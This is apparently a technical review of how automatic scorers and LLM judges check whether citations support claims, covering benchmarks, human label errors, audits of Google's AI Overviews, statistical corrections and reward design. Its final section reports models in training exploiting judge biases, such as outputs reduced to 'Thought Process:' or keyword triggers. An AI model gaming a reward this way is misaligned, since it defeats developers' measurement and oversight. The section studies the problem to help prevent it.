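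Fine-tuning the entailment model on part of ExpertQA raised recall to 0.91 and lowered precision only to 0.82. The model probably learned how much background knowledge the experts took for granted. That makes it useful for evaluating similar answers, but it may not suit a stricter audience.

Malaviya and colleagues also tested a version of FActScore that searched Google, comparing its results with the experts' judgments of whether each sentence was true. Its F1 was 0.92 for true sentences and 0.12 for false ones. They counted a sentence as true if its average over atomic facts reached 0.5, which partly explains the low score for false sentences. A sentence with three true facts and one false one would average 0.75 and count as true. The overall F1 of 0.84 is high only because the experts considered most of the sentences correct.

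### Larger collections

In *AttributionBench*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2024) combined data from seven labelled datasets, including the New Bing examples, ExpertQA, *Attributed Question Answering* and the 2023 audit of search engines. They reduced every label to "attributable" or "not attributable" and balanced the two, so a scorer that always gave the same answer would get 50% accuracy. Four datasets supplied both training and test examples, and the other three only test examples.

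| Scorer | Macro-F1, four datasets used in training | Macro-F1, three new datasets |
|---|---|---|
| T5 entailment model, as released | 72.2 | 80.5 |
| GPT-4, asked to reason first | 73.3 | 78.9 |
| GPT-3.5, asked to reason first | 69.7 | 77.9 |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 77.7 | 81.9 |
| FLAN-T5, 11 billion parameters, fine-tuned | 78.5 | 81.1 |

Even after fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 reached only about 80%. The older T5 entailment model was close behind GPT-4 on one group of datasets and ahead of it on the other. On ExpertQA, no scorer exceeded 62%. Stricter prompts hardly helped, because an increase in false rejections largely offset the drop in false acceptances. Showing GPT-3.5 the question didn't help either, because it sometimes rejected a well-supported claim for not answering the question.

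Li and colleagues then read 321 of GPT-3.5's errors. In 66%, the model had missed a detail or failed to draw a simple inference. For example, it accepted the claim that a man became a traitor to his party when the source described him only as a leader who fell out of favor with the regime. The researchers attributed another 26.8% to the annotators having more information than the model. The annotators had access to whole web pages and had often read earlier claims in the same answer, while the model was given only the extract that an annotator had copied out.

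Their examples of mismatch suggest that some disagreements have other causes. In one, the annotators accepted the claim that Ireland last qualified for the World Cup in 2002. The extract supports this, since it states that by 2026 Ireland will not have played in the finals since a campaign "24 years earlier", which gives 2002. GPT-3.5 failed at the subtraction and rejected the claim, and the researchers wrongly concluded that the extract alone could not support it. In another case, the annotators rejected the claim that Kellie Pickler won season 16 of *Dancing with the Stars*, but GPT-3.5 accepted it. Most readers would probably agree with GPT-3.5, because the cited article is about season 16 and names "Pickler" as the winner.

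#### Labels by construction

Hu and colleagues generated the CAQA benchmark from a knowledge graph, mostly without human annotation. A program starts with the chain of facts that supports an answer. It deletes one fact to create a partially supportive citation, replaces the answer with another entity of the same type to create a contradictory one, and substitutes unrelated facts about the same subject to create an irrelevant one. ChatGPT then turns the facts into prose. Because the label follows from the edit, the program can label 161,100 examples at little cost. Human annotators largely agreed with its labels.

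Hu and colleagues tested 25 scorers. Without training on CAQA, all had trouble telling the kinds of failure apart, especially partial support. GPT models did worst when the evidence formed a chain or when several conditions had to hold for one entity, while other models did worst when each citation supported a separate part of the answer.

After training on CAQA, most of the language models exceeded 90% F1 on every label. The training and test examples came from the same program, so a model can raise its score by learning patterns specific to that program. The trained models also beat existing specialized scorers on a dataset from outside CAQA, which is better evidence of their ability.

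#### LLM-AggreFact

MiniCheck's developers assembled LLM-AggreFact from 11 datasets of claims and source documents, ranging from news summaries and meeting notes to answers from search engines. Ding and colleagues ran six scorers on eight of the datasets, with 7,336 labelled pairs in all. MiniCheck had the highest AUROC on four datasets, BERTScore on two, an entailment model on one, and a mixture of word overlap and embedding similarity on one. The entailment model's AUROC ranged from 0.95 on one dataset to 0.49, slightly worse than guessing, on another, a difference that an average over the whole collection would have hidden.

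### People and GPT-4o at TREC

The largest comparison on complete systems comes from TREC 2024. Thakur and colleagues obtained nearly 11,000 human labels for 45 submissions' answers to 36 questions. Each label covered one sentence paired with one cited passage, and GPT-4o labelled the same pairs. Both the NIST-trained assessors and the model were given only the sentence and the passage, usually 500 to 1,000 characters long, without the rest of the page.

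For 22 questions, the assessors worked from scratch. They and GPT-4o chose the same one of three labels 56% of the time.

| Label | Human assessors | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Full support | 2,752 | 3,110 |
| Partial support | 1,652 | 2,421 |
| No support | 2,338 | 1,211 |

GPT-4o gave "no support" about half as often as people did. With these totals, chance would produce 34% agreement, so the kappa is only about 0.33. Yet GPT-4o and people ranked the submissions similarly, with a Kendall's tau above 0.79. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that two rankings place in the same order, minus the share placed in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.79 means that GPT-4o and people agreed on which of two submissions was better for about 90% of pairs.

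For the other 14 questions, the assessors could see GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and agreement rose to 72%. The questions were different, which may explain some of the increase. But people also tend to accept a plausible suggestion, so this agreement is weaker evidence that GPT-4o's labels are right.

To study the disagreements, Thakur and colleagues then had another person carefully reassess 537 pairs. This judge's kappa was 0.27 with GPT-4o and 0.07 with the original assessors. Both figures are low, perhaps because the study focused on difficult cases, but they suggest that GPT-4o's mistakes do not account for all the disagreement. In one example, an answer states that Taylor Swift became "less naive and more discerning" as she matured. The passage quotes a source who calls her "way less naive" after a breakup. GPT-4o labeled this partial support, which seems right, while the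 assessor labeled it no support.

### Whether a good scorer stays good

An evaluator with a new set of answers usually picks a scorer that did well in someone else's test. Ding and colleagues examined whether this is safe in an audit from June 2026. They ran eight scorers: word overlap, two embedding models, a mixture of overlap and embeddings, BERTScore, two entailment models and MiniCheck. Their main material was the 1,610 test examples from AttributionBench's four principal datasets, plus 2,150 from HAGRID, another set of long answers with citations. They also tried Claude Opus 4.8 as an LLM judge on 480 examples. The AUROCs for the most informative scorers were:

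| Dataset | BERTScore | Entailment, trained on MultiNLI | Entailment, trained on FEVER | MiniCheck | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Attributed Question Answering* | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| LFQA | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| 2023 search engine audit | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| ExpertQA | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| HAGRID | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.79 | Not tested |

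The MultiNLI model was the best of the eight automatic scorers on short answers but barely better than guessing on LFQA's long ones, where BERTScore was best. The eight scorers' rankings on these two datasets were negatively correlated, with a Kendall's tau of −0.64. Ding and colleagues counted a scorer as transferring if it stayed within the best scorer's margin of error on every dataset, and none of the eight did.

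Long evidence is a plausible cause of the entailment model's failure on LFQA, where the evidence averages 321 words. The same model was the best scorer on HAGRID, whose answers are also long but cite short quotations, so long answers alone don't explain the failure. Evidence length can't be the only cause either, because the model scored 0.93 on *Attributed Question Answering* and 0.60 on ExpertQA with evidence of similar length. The failure is also more specific to this model than to entailment models in general, since the FEVER version did considerably better on LFQA.

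MiniCheck was the most consistent of the eight scorers. It was not the best on any of the five datasets in the table, but on average it fell only 0.044 short of the best scorer on each. Its lead over the others is harder to predict than to see in hindsight. Ding and colleagues simulated an evaluator who picks the scorer with the best average on three of AttributionBench's datasets and then uses it on the fourth. With LFQA as the fourth, the evaluator would pick the MultiNLI model and lose 0.38 compared with BERTScore. With *Attributed Question Answering* as the fourth, the evaluator would pick BERTScore and lose 0.21. The average loss was 0.172, about four times MiniCheck's. These results support the researchers' recommendation to label a sample of the target data and test candidate scorers on it.

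The LLM judge had no comparable collapse, even though the researchers cut its evidence to 1,500 characters, which would remove part of a typical LFQA source. It was the only scorer with a tolerable result on ExpertQA. But it cost about 100 times as much as the automatic scorers. Its figures also exclude the 15% of examples for which it returned no valid score, and scoring those examples as 0.50 lowers its AUROCs by two or three points.

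The two frontier judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, had a kappa of 0.83 with each other but only about 0.47 with people. Their accuracy ranged from around 90% on *Attributed Question Answering* to around 60% on ExpertQA. On the search engine answers, their kappa with each other was even higher, at 0.90, but they still diverged from the human labels. Either the models share mistakes or the human labels contain mistakes that both models avoid, and the kappas are not enough to tell which.

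The audit covers only single claims in English. Ding and colleagues did not test whether using a different scorer would change which system ranks first.

### Eight judges on one report

In July 2026, Leung and colleagues compared eight LLM judges on 624 pairs of claims and citations from a single long report on 25 topics, from sourdough to black holes. The researchers had altered about 60% of the claims, for instance by changing a date, reversing cause and effect or citing a real page on the wrong subject. After these changes, 18.4% of the citations supported their claims. The table shows F1 for supported claims.

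| Judge | F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.750 | 0.701 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.726 | 0.675 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.724 | 0.653 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.710 | 0.649 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.708 | 0.632 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.671 | 0.580 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.670 | 0.615 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.649 | 0.590 |

Because the margins of error overlap, the order means little, but the judges do differ in the kind of mistake they make. GPT-5.4-mini rejected 18% of the supported claims and GPT-OSS-120B rejected 47%, although their F1 scores are almost the same. Working back from the published rates gives approximate counts:

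| Judge | Good citations rejected, of 115 | Bad citations accepted, of 509 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 21 | 71 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 54 | 12 |

A publisher who wants to catch every bad citation would prefer the second judge, and one who can't tolerate many false alarms would prefer the first. F1 doesn't show which judge suits which publisher. Leung and colleagues conclude that judges mainly err by rejecting good citations, because the judges they tested caught at least about 86% of every type of altered claim. This conclusion fits GPT-OSS-120B well, but GPT-5.4-mini accepted far more bad citations than it rejected good ones.

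The correct labels were not fully independent of the judges under test. A panel of six models proposed the labels for human review, and it included two of the eight judges, GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6. Opus ranked first on support. The reviewer confirmed every decision on which the panel was unanimous. People may well have reached the same verdicts without seeing the panel's, but the study's design can't show that.

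The panel split on support for 115 pairs, which left the reviewer with a real choice. None of the six models matched that choice on more than 67% of these pairs. Opus's F1 fell to 0.672 on them, while GPT-5.4-mini's rose to 0.780, the highest of the eight. The subset is small and unusually difficult, so this doesn't establish that GPT-5.4-mini is the better judge, but it does suggest that Opus ranks first in the full table partly because of how the labels were made.

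### Mistakes in the human labels

In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) checked how often the human labels used to judge scorers are themselves wrong. They took 1,749 examples from 14 datasets, 11 of which come from LLM-AggreFact, and had four language models judge each example and explain the verdict. If a model disagreed with the human label and its reasoning passed three further checks, for completeness, coherence and soundness, two of the researchers examined the example by hand. This left 344 examples to inspect, which took about four minutes each.

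| Finding | Examples | Share of all 1,749 |
|---|---|---|
| The original label was wrong | 117 | 6.7% |
| The example was ambiguous | 159 | 9.1% |
| The model was wrong | 68 | 3.9% |

In these disagreements, the label was wrong more often than the model, partly because the researchers looked only at cases where the model's argument was good. The figure of 6.7% is a minimum for the share of wrong labels, because nobody checked the examples where all four models agreed with the label.

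The two annotators often disagreed about which cases were ambiguous. They agreed on only 52.4% in the first round, and the researchers had to review many of the others again. The most common problem, found in 38% of the ambiguous examples, was incomplete or indirect information in the document, such as a surname where the claim had a full name. In 30%, the wording had more than one reasonable meaning. Another 20% depended on outside knowledge. For example, one claim mentions the "Red Devils" and its source mentions "United". Both are names for Manchester United, so a football fan would accept the claim, but someone else might not. A further 10% involved rounding, much like the two salary figures that GPT-4 had treated as equal.

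Correcting the wrong labels and removing the ambiguous examples raised every scorer's macro-F1 and changed the order:

| Scorer | Before cleaning | Rank | After cleaning | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 1 | 86.0 | 1 |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 73.4 | 2 | 81.2 | 5 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 3 | 85.4 | 2 |
| R1-Qwen 32B | 70.8 | 4 | 82.9 | 3 |
| R1-Llama 70B | 69.7 | 5 | 81.7 | 4 |

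The cleaning may have favored general language models over MiniCheck, because Seo and colleagues used four such models to select which examples to question. They left those four out of the comparison, but o1 comes from the same company as two of them and probably makes similar judgments. MiniCheck did much better than o1 on the ambiguous examples, with a macro-F1 of 30.9 against 9.4 on the original labels. The selection explains some of this gap too, because an example could enter the ambiguous set only if a language model had disagreed with its label.

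Nine worked examples in the prompt improved 11 of the 12 general models that Seo and colleagues tested. Like the gains from fine-tuning on ExpertQA, this suggests that scorers and people often use different thresholds for counting a claim as supported, and that scorers can learn a particular group's threshold from a few examples.

### The best score a scorer could get

Label errors limit measured accuracy. On the 1,749 examples before cleaning, a perfect scorer would lose 6.7 points to wrong labels. If it matched the label on half of the ambiguous examples, it would lose about another 4.5, for a measured accuracy of roughly 89%. Seo and colleagues had already discarded about 42% of the examples they collected because they judged the claim unclear or impossible to verify when read by itself, so the limit may be lower on the datasets as published.

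Against a ceiling of 89%, the results of about 80% on AttributionBench are better than they look, but still about 9 points short. Small differences near the ceiling are also hard to interpret. If one scorer gets 87% and another 89%, the second may just have reproduced more of the annotators' mistakes. Fine-tuning on labels from the same annotators makes this more likely, and can even push a scorer above the ceiling.

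An automatic scorer can agree with human raters more often than they agree with each other, although papers sometimes treat agreement between two people as the ceiling. Suppose two people are each right on 90% of yes-or-no verdicts and their mistakes are independent. They will agree 82% of the time, when both are right (81%) or both are wrong (1%), while a flawless scorer would agree with each of them 90% of the time. A majority vote of five such people would be right 99% of the time, which is a good reason to pay for several raters. But extra raters help only with careless mistakes. If an example is ambiguous, five people may split three to two, and another five might split the other way.

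## How scorer errors change published figures and trained models

In 2026, two teams audited the citations in Google's AI Overviews. Xu and colleagues found that 11.0% of claims lacked support from the cited pages, while Agnoli and colleagues found that 52.9% of cited health statements lacked it. Both figures could be right, because the teams asked Google different questions, counted different units and used scorers that make different mistakes.

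### Two audits of AI Overviews

Xu and colleagues sent Google 55,393 trending searches between March 13 and April 21, 2026, and got 7,583 overviews. Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, a language model from xAI, split the overviews into atomic claims and compared each claim with the text of every page that its overview cited. The 98,020 verdicts were:

| Label | Meaning | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page directly supports the claim | 84.6% |
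| Vague | The pages support it only in broader or less specific terms | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The pages conflict | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A page contradicts the claim | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No page supports it | 7.0% |

The last three labels make up the 11.0%. Two annotators then rechecked 100 verdicts, 20 for each label. They confirmed all 60 unfavorable verdicts and 38 of the 40 favorable ones, and judged the other two too favorable. Favorable verdicts cover 89% of the claims, so if both misjudged claims had no support, the same 5% error rate among favorable verdicts across the whole audit would raise the unsupported share from 11.0% to about 15.5%.

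Agnoli and colleagues sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of realistic health conversations, between September 16 and 18, 2026. Google returned 3,481 overviews. The researchers treated each paragraph or bullet point, with its own citations, as one statement.

| Type of statement | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Scorable against its cited pages | 12,175 | 50.6% |
| Factual but uncited | 4,996 | 20.8% |
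| Heading or conversational text | 4,271 | 17.8% |
| Indeterminate, because a cited page was unreadable | 2,618 | 10.9% |

HallOumi, the strict open checker, processed the cited pages in overlapping windows of 1,600 tokens. A sentence passed if any one window supported it, and a statement passed if at least half of its factual sentences did. Under this rule, 47.1% of the scorable statements passed.

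### Where the gap comes from

The subject matter doesn't explain the gap. Health claims were supported more often than those in any other category in Xu and colleagues' audit (94.8%), although Google produced only 74 health overviews for them. The form of the questions may matter more. About two-thirds of the trending searches had two or three words, while the HealthBench questions averaged 44 words and some were whole conversations. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that this made their overviews harder to support. But it can't explain the whole gap, because support rose only to 49.9% when they kept just the single-message questions of 44 words or fewer.

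The two rules for counting support probably explain more. Xu and colleagues accepted a claim if any page cited anywhere in the overview supported it. Agnoli and colleagues consulted only the pages cited for that statement. They also scored sentences, which often contain several facts, while Xu and colleagues scored the facts one by one. Applied to the Veldon Bridge answer with a flawless scorer, the rules give these results:

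| Sentence | Xu and colleagues' rule | Agnoli and colleagues' rule |
|---|---|---|
| S1: It opened in 1931 and was designed by Ada Renn. | Two supported claims | Unsupported, as neither page alone establishes the sentence |
| S2: It is 400 metres long. | Supported | Supported |
| S3: It has been listed since 1988. | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| S4: It replaced a ferry. | Supported by passage 1, which other sentences cite | Left out, as it has no citation |
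| S5: It closed in 2004. | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| Support rate | 4 of 6, or 67% | 1 of 4, or 25% |

The audits also used different scorers. Grok could mark claims as supported when a page supports them only loosely, whereas HallOumi is stricter than people. Agnoli and colleagues estimate that a checker without HallOumi's strict bias would have found 56.7% of the statements supported. Strictness therefore accounts for about 10 of the 42 percentage points between the audits.

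Unreadable pages have the opposite effect. Xu and colleagues didn't collect pages from social media and video sites, which made up about 14% of the citations, so they counted a claim as unsupported if its only support was on such a page. This affected at most 5,658 claims. If all of them had support, the unsupported rate would fall from 11.0% to 5.3%. Weather pages caused a similar problem, because the forecast had often changed by the time the page was crawled. Agnoli and colleagues instead excluded indeterminate statements. None of these had support from a readable page, so they would otherwise have counted as unsupported. Counting them all as unsupported would lower the support rate to 38.8%, and counting them all as supported would raise it to 56.5%. Xu and colleagues reported far fewer failures despite their harsher rule for missing pages, so applying the same rule to both audits would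 widen the gap.

Nobody has scored one set of overviews both ways, so it isn't possible to divide the 42 points exactly among these causes.

### Support and medical accuracy

Agnoli and colleagues also tested whether better-supported overviews were more accurate. GPT-4.1 graded each overview against criteria that physicians had written for the question, such as a fact to include or a dangerous recommendation to avoid. The Spearman correlation between an overview's support rate and its score for accuracy and completeness was .01. This measure compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1. Overviews with no citations earned 40.4% of the available points, and those with citations earned 39.2%.

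Several things weaken this evidence. Missing content accounted for 89% of the accuracy points that overviews lost, and a support score can't detect omissions. Each overview with citations had only about four scorable statements, and HallOumi's labels differed from human labels on about a fifth of the statements people checked. Support rates for single overviews are therefore noisy, which pulls any correlation toward zero. Still, the audit gives no reason to replace a medical check with a support score. Physicians had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid for 2,065 of the overviews, and 22.2% of those overviews made such a claim.

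### Correcting a rate for the scorer's mistakes

An evaluator who knows how often a scorer errs can estimate the rate that human labels would have given. The calculation needs two figures. Sensitivity is the share of supported statements that the scorer passes, and specificity is the share of unsupported statements that it rejects. The scorer's passes consist of supported statements that it passes correctly and unsupported ones that it passes by mistake:

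observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

observed rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes it for language model judges.

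Agnoli and colleagues estimated HallOumi's error rates from 100 statements that they checked by hand. People considered 67 of these supported, and HallOumi passed 51 of the 67, so its sensitivity was 51/67, or 0.761. It wrongly passed 3 of the other 33, so its specificity was 30/33, or 0.909. The corrected rate is:

(0.471 + 0.909 − 1) / (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) = 0.380 / 0.670 = 0.567

If 567 of 1,000 statements have support, HallOumi passes 76.1% of them, or about 432, and 9.1% of the other 433, or about 39. The total is about 471, which matches the observed 47.1%.

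#### Why the interval stays wide

The uncorrected rate has a 95% confidence interval of only 46.1% to 48.2%, because it rests on 12,175 verdicts. The corrected rate has one of 45.3% to 68.6%, because the error rates rest on 67 and 33 statements. The correction also divides by 0.670, which magnifies any uncertainty by about half. A few different verdicts in the hand-checked sample would have moved the estimate by several points:

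| Passed, of 67 supported | Wrongly passed, of 33 unsupported | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 3 | 56.7% |
| 51 | 1 | 60.3% |
| 51 | 5 | 52.4% |
| 47 | 3 | 62.3% |
| 55 | 3 | 52.1% |

More hand labels would narrow the interval, while running HallOumi on another 100,000 statements would hardly narrow it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* shows how to allocate the hand labels to make the interval as short as possible.

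Another method, prediction-powered inference, starts from the human rate in the labelled sample and adjusts it for how unusual that sample was. HallOumi passed 54% of the sample but 47.1% of all scorable statements, so the sample was easier than average. The simplest version subtracts the difference from the human rate of 67%:

0.67 + (0.471 − 0.54) = 0.60

If the 100 statements were a random sample, the interval would run from roughly 52% to 68%, narrower than the Rogan–Gladen interval. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares the two methods and also finds that prediction-powered inference can give more precise estimates from the same labels.

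Neither method removes mistakes in the human labels. Each of the 100 statements was labeled by only one of two coders, so the corrected figure estimates what those coders would have concluded, including any errors they shared.

#### When the correction fails

The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect scorer and 0 for one that passes supported and unsupported statements equally often. Fiedler (2026) explains in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that the variance of the corrected rate grows with 1/J², so the corrected rate is almost useless when the scorer is weak. With a J of 0.1, a one-point error in the observed rate becomes a ten-point error in the corrected rate.

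A scorer's error rates can also differ between the systems it grades. Fiedler had two judges grade biology answers from Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, two small open models. One judge had a J of 0.18 on Gemma's answers and 0.53 on Qwen's. When one set of hand labels was used to correct both models' biology scores, the less accurate model came out ahead with statistical confidence. Attribution scorers have the same problem. In *EXPERTQA*, AutoAIS accepted most of the good citations from one system but few of the good ones from another, so the same correction would not work for both.

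The correction also can't help when a scorer finds no failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge for agents that handle customer transactions. The judge reported a failure rate of 0% for one batch of conversations. Either the batch had no failures or the judge missed them all, and only human labels can show which.

### Why deep research agents scored so low

In May 2026, *Cited but Not Verified* reported support rates for 14 models working as deep research agents. Each model searched the web and wrote a report with citations. A program extracted the citations, which could be numbered markers, footnotes or links, and divided the text into sentences. It assigned a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it in that passage. It then fetched each cited page, and a language model judged whether the page was on the sentence's topic and, separately, whether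 it supported the sentence's facts.

| Model | Link works | On topic | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

Those were the highest and lowest support rates of the 14, along with three in between. In a second experiment, the researchers varied the maximum number of tool calls, mostly searches and page visits. The support rate fell as the limit rose, but at every setting at least 92% of the links worked and led to a page on the right topic.

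| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

*Cited but Not Verified* attributes the decline to information overload, suggesting that a model confuses pages more often when it has read more of them. That is plausible, but several features of the scoring could produce failures even in a faithful report.

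The most obvious scorer error is assigning one citation to all the sentences before it. Suppose a report reads, "The Veldon Bridge is popular with cyclists. It opened in 1931," with a citation to passage 1 at the end. The program tests both sentences against passage 1, and the first fails, although the model may never have meant the citation to cover it. The first sentence's real fault is a missing citation rather than a false one.

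The program also judges each sentence against one page at a time, so S1, which needs both of its passages, would fail twice. An agent that reads more pages probably writes more sentences that rely on more than one page, so its support rate could fall without any loss of accuracy.

Truncated pages may also have lowered the scores somewhat. The relevance judge received only the first 5,000 characters of each page, perhaps 800 words. *Cited but Not Verified* doesn't specify whether the judge of factual support had the same limit. If it did, it missed any evidence further down the page. A page's opening usually reveals its topic but not every fact it contains, so truncation would produce this pattern of high relevance and low support. It would explain the decline with more searching only if the later searches led to longer documents.

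The judge gave no credit when it was uncertain, which also lowers the rates. The researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand to calibrate it, but they published no sensitivity or specificity, so readers can't correct the figures. GPT-5.4's 47.7% would become about 50% if the judge had the error rates that Leung and colleagues found for GPT-5.4-mini, and about 90% if it had those of GPT-OSS-120B. Their test used deliberately altered claims, so its error rates may not apply to ordinary reports, but the range indicates that the raw figure alone is weak evidence of the true rate.

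Scoring errors explain the decline less easily than they explain the level. If the judge's error rates are constant, they shrink the differences between true rates by a factor of J, so correcting for them would make the decline steeper. Scoring errors can explain the decline only if they become more common as reports get longer and draw on more sources. The two features of the program described above could have that effect. Rescoring a sample of the 150-call reports by hand, using all of a sentence's citations and the full pages, would show whether they do.

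### Anchoring verdicts to human labels

In July 2026, Goo, Kim and colleagues published *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, which measured how much a published rate depends on the scorer. Four open models answered questions about scientific literature, both directly and through two existing research systems. Five scorers checked the same citations, and the share they marked as unsupported ranged from about 3% to 18%. The scorers mostly agreed on which citations had support, but when one scorer marked a citation as unsupported, another usually marked it as supported.

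Their remedy is to test the scorer on claims that people have labelled, then use those labels to set its threshold. The table compares three scorers' results on SciFact, whose claims have human labels, with the same scorers' verdicts on 300 citations from the research systems.

| Scorer | Supported SciFact claims accepted | Unsupported SciFact claims rejected | System citations accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
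| AttrScore, 3 billion parameters | 90% | 54% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% | 93% |
| DeBERTa entailment model | 25% | 97% | 82% |

Goo and colleagues argue that the stricter scorers give high unsupported rates largely because they reject good citations. But DeBERTa accepted 82% of the systems' citations, so it must have been much less strict with them than with SciFact. Putting its SciFact error rates into the correction formula gives an impossible support rate of about 360%. Evidently, a scorer's error rates measured against human labels on one collection don't hold for another.

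To set the threshold, Goo and colleagues use a method called split conformal prediction. It works as follows:

1. Collect citations that people have labelled unsupported, say 99 of them.
2. Run the scorer on all 99 and sort their scores from lowest to highest.
3. Choose the share of unsupported citations to catch, say 90%.
4. Set the threshold at the 90th-lowest score. In general, with n citations and a target of 1 − α, its position is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
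5. Flag every new citation that scores at or below the threshold.

If a new unsupported citation resembles the 99, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 possible positions among their scores. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being flagged, no matter how poor the scorer is. But a poor scorer also flags many good citations, which increases the workload.

When set to catch 90% of unsupported citations, the method did so in its first test on held-out data, but those citations were easy to detect. Goo and colleagues had created them by pairing claims with unrelated passages from the same paper, and the scorer gave these pairs an average score of 0.20. SciFact's unsupported claims, which cite evidence on the right topic, averaged 0.50, and the same threshold caught 37% of them. Raising the threshold until it caught 90% of them meant flagging about 46% of the systems' citations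 for review.

Goo and colleagues therefore recommend labelling at least 200 citations from the system being checked. This is sound advice, but their instructions call for labelling *flagged* citations. Those all score below the old threshold, so a threshold calculated from them can't be higher than the old one, and the purpose was to raise it. A random sample of all the system's citations would avoid this problem, but it would require more labels to find enough unsupported ones.

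### Support scores as training rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a prompt, a scorer gives each one a reward, and training makes the answers with higher rewards more likely. Since at least 2022, developers have based rewards on a scorer's verdict about whether the cited sources support the answer. When they do, the scorer's mistakes change the model's behavior as well as its published score.

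GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B illustrate the risk, since their F1 scores in Leung and colleagues' test were nearly equal although the first was lenient and the second strict. Suppose a developer gives 1 point for each citation that passes, takes away 1 point for each that fails, and gives nothing for a sentence without a citation. The average rewards would be:

| | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
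| Good citations that pass | 82% | 53% |
| Bad citations that pass | 14% | 2% |
| Average reward for a good citation | +0.63 | +0.06 |
| Average reward for a bad citation | −0.72 | −0.95 |
| A citation pays if its chance of being good exceeds | 53% | 94% |

With a perfect judge, the last figure would be 50%. Training with GPT-5.4-mini as the judge would thus lead the model to cite whenever a citation is a little more likely to be good than bad. Training with GPT-OSS-120B would lead it to leave out every citation that isn't almost certain to be good, including many useful ones. Leung and colleagues likewise predict that a strict judge may make a model cite too little or hedge too much, and that a lenient one may reward bad citations. They didn't train any models to test this.

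#### Random errors

The effect of scorer errors on training depends on the reward scheme. If the model must cite something and training compares each answer's reward with its group's average, a constant rate of false acceptance raises every reward equally and cancels out. The average reward for a good citation then exceeds that for a bad one by J, the quantity in the correction formula. J is about 0.68 for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.51 for GPT-OSS-120B. If their errors were random, training with either judge would produce the same behavior, but more slowly with GPT-OSS-120B.

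Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) tested this theory in *Rate or Fate?* by training models on coding tasks with deliberately unreliable rewards. The models learned when J was above zero, stalled at zero and got worse below it. The type of error still made some difference. According to *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi (2026), at a J of 0.3 the models scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards.

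*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), another study of code, found even smaller differences. The best average reward was 0.892 when the false rejection and false acceptance rates were both 5%. It was 0.896 when only the false rejection rate was raised to 50%, and 0.878 when only the false acceptance rate was. These results come from single training runs, and the paper warns against inferring a general preference for one kind of error.

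#### Errors that a model can exploit

Real judges make systematic errors that models can learn to exploit, and Gupta and Joshi conclude that this matters more than the error rate. In one experiment they describe, a checker wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python", and the share of correct answers fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. In another, the judge tended to accept answers that opened like a chain of reasoning, and by the end of training 94% of the model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:".

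Models do not learn to exploit every weakness in a judge. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gave a judge one bias at a time and compared its rewards with those of an unbiased judge. When the bias favored certain words or self-praise, the biased reward kept rising on both datasets while the unbiased one stalled or fell. A bias toward a certain tone had no such effect on one dataset, and a bias toward a certain format had none on the other. One explanation, which fits other experiments in Gupta and Joshi's survey, is that a model exploits a weakness only if it happens to produce the trigger often enough during training and is reliably rewarded for it.

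These experiments concern mathematics, code and general instructions, so their relevance to citations is indirect. The judges in Leung and colleagues' test missed about 14% of sentences that mixed true and false details, credited a statement to the wrong person or understated a figure, more than for other kinds of error. A model that often writes such sentences could learn that they are rewarded. Even a judge that makes few errors may not prevent unwanted behavior. When Pham and colleagues rewarded their model for supported sentences, it learned to copy its sources.

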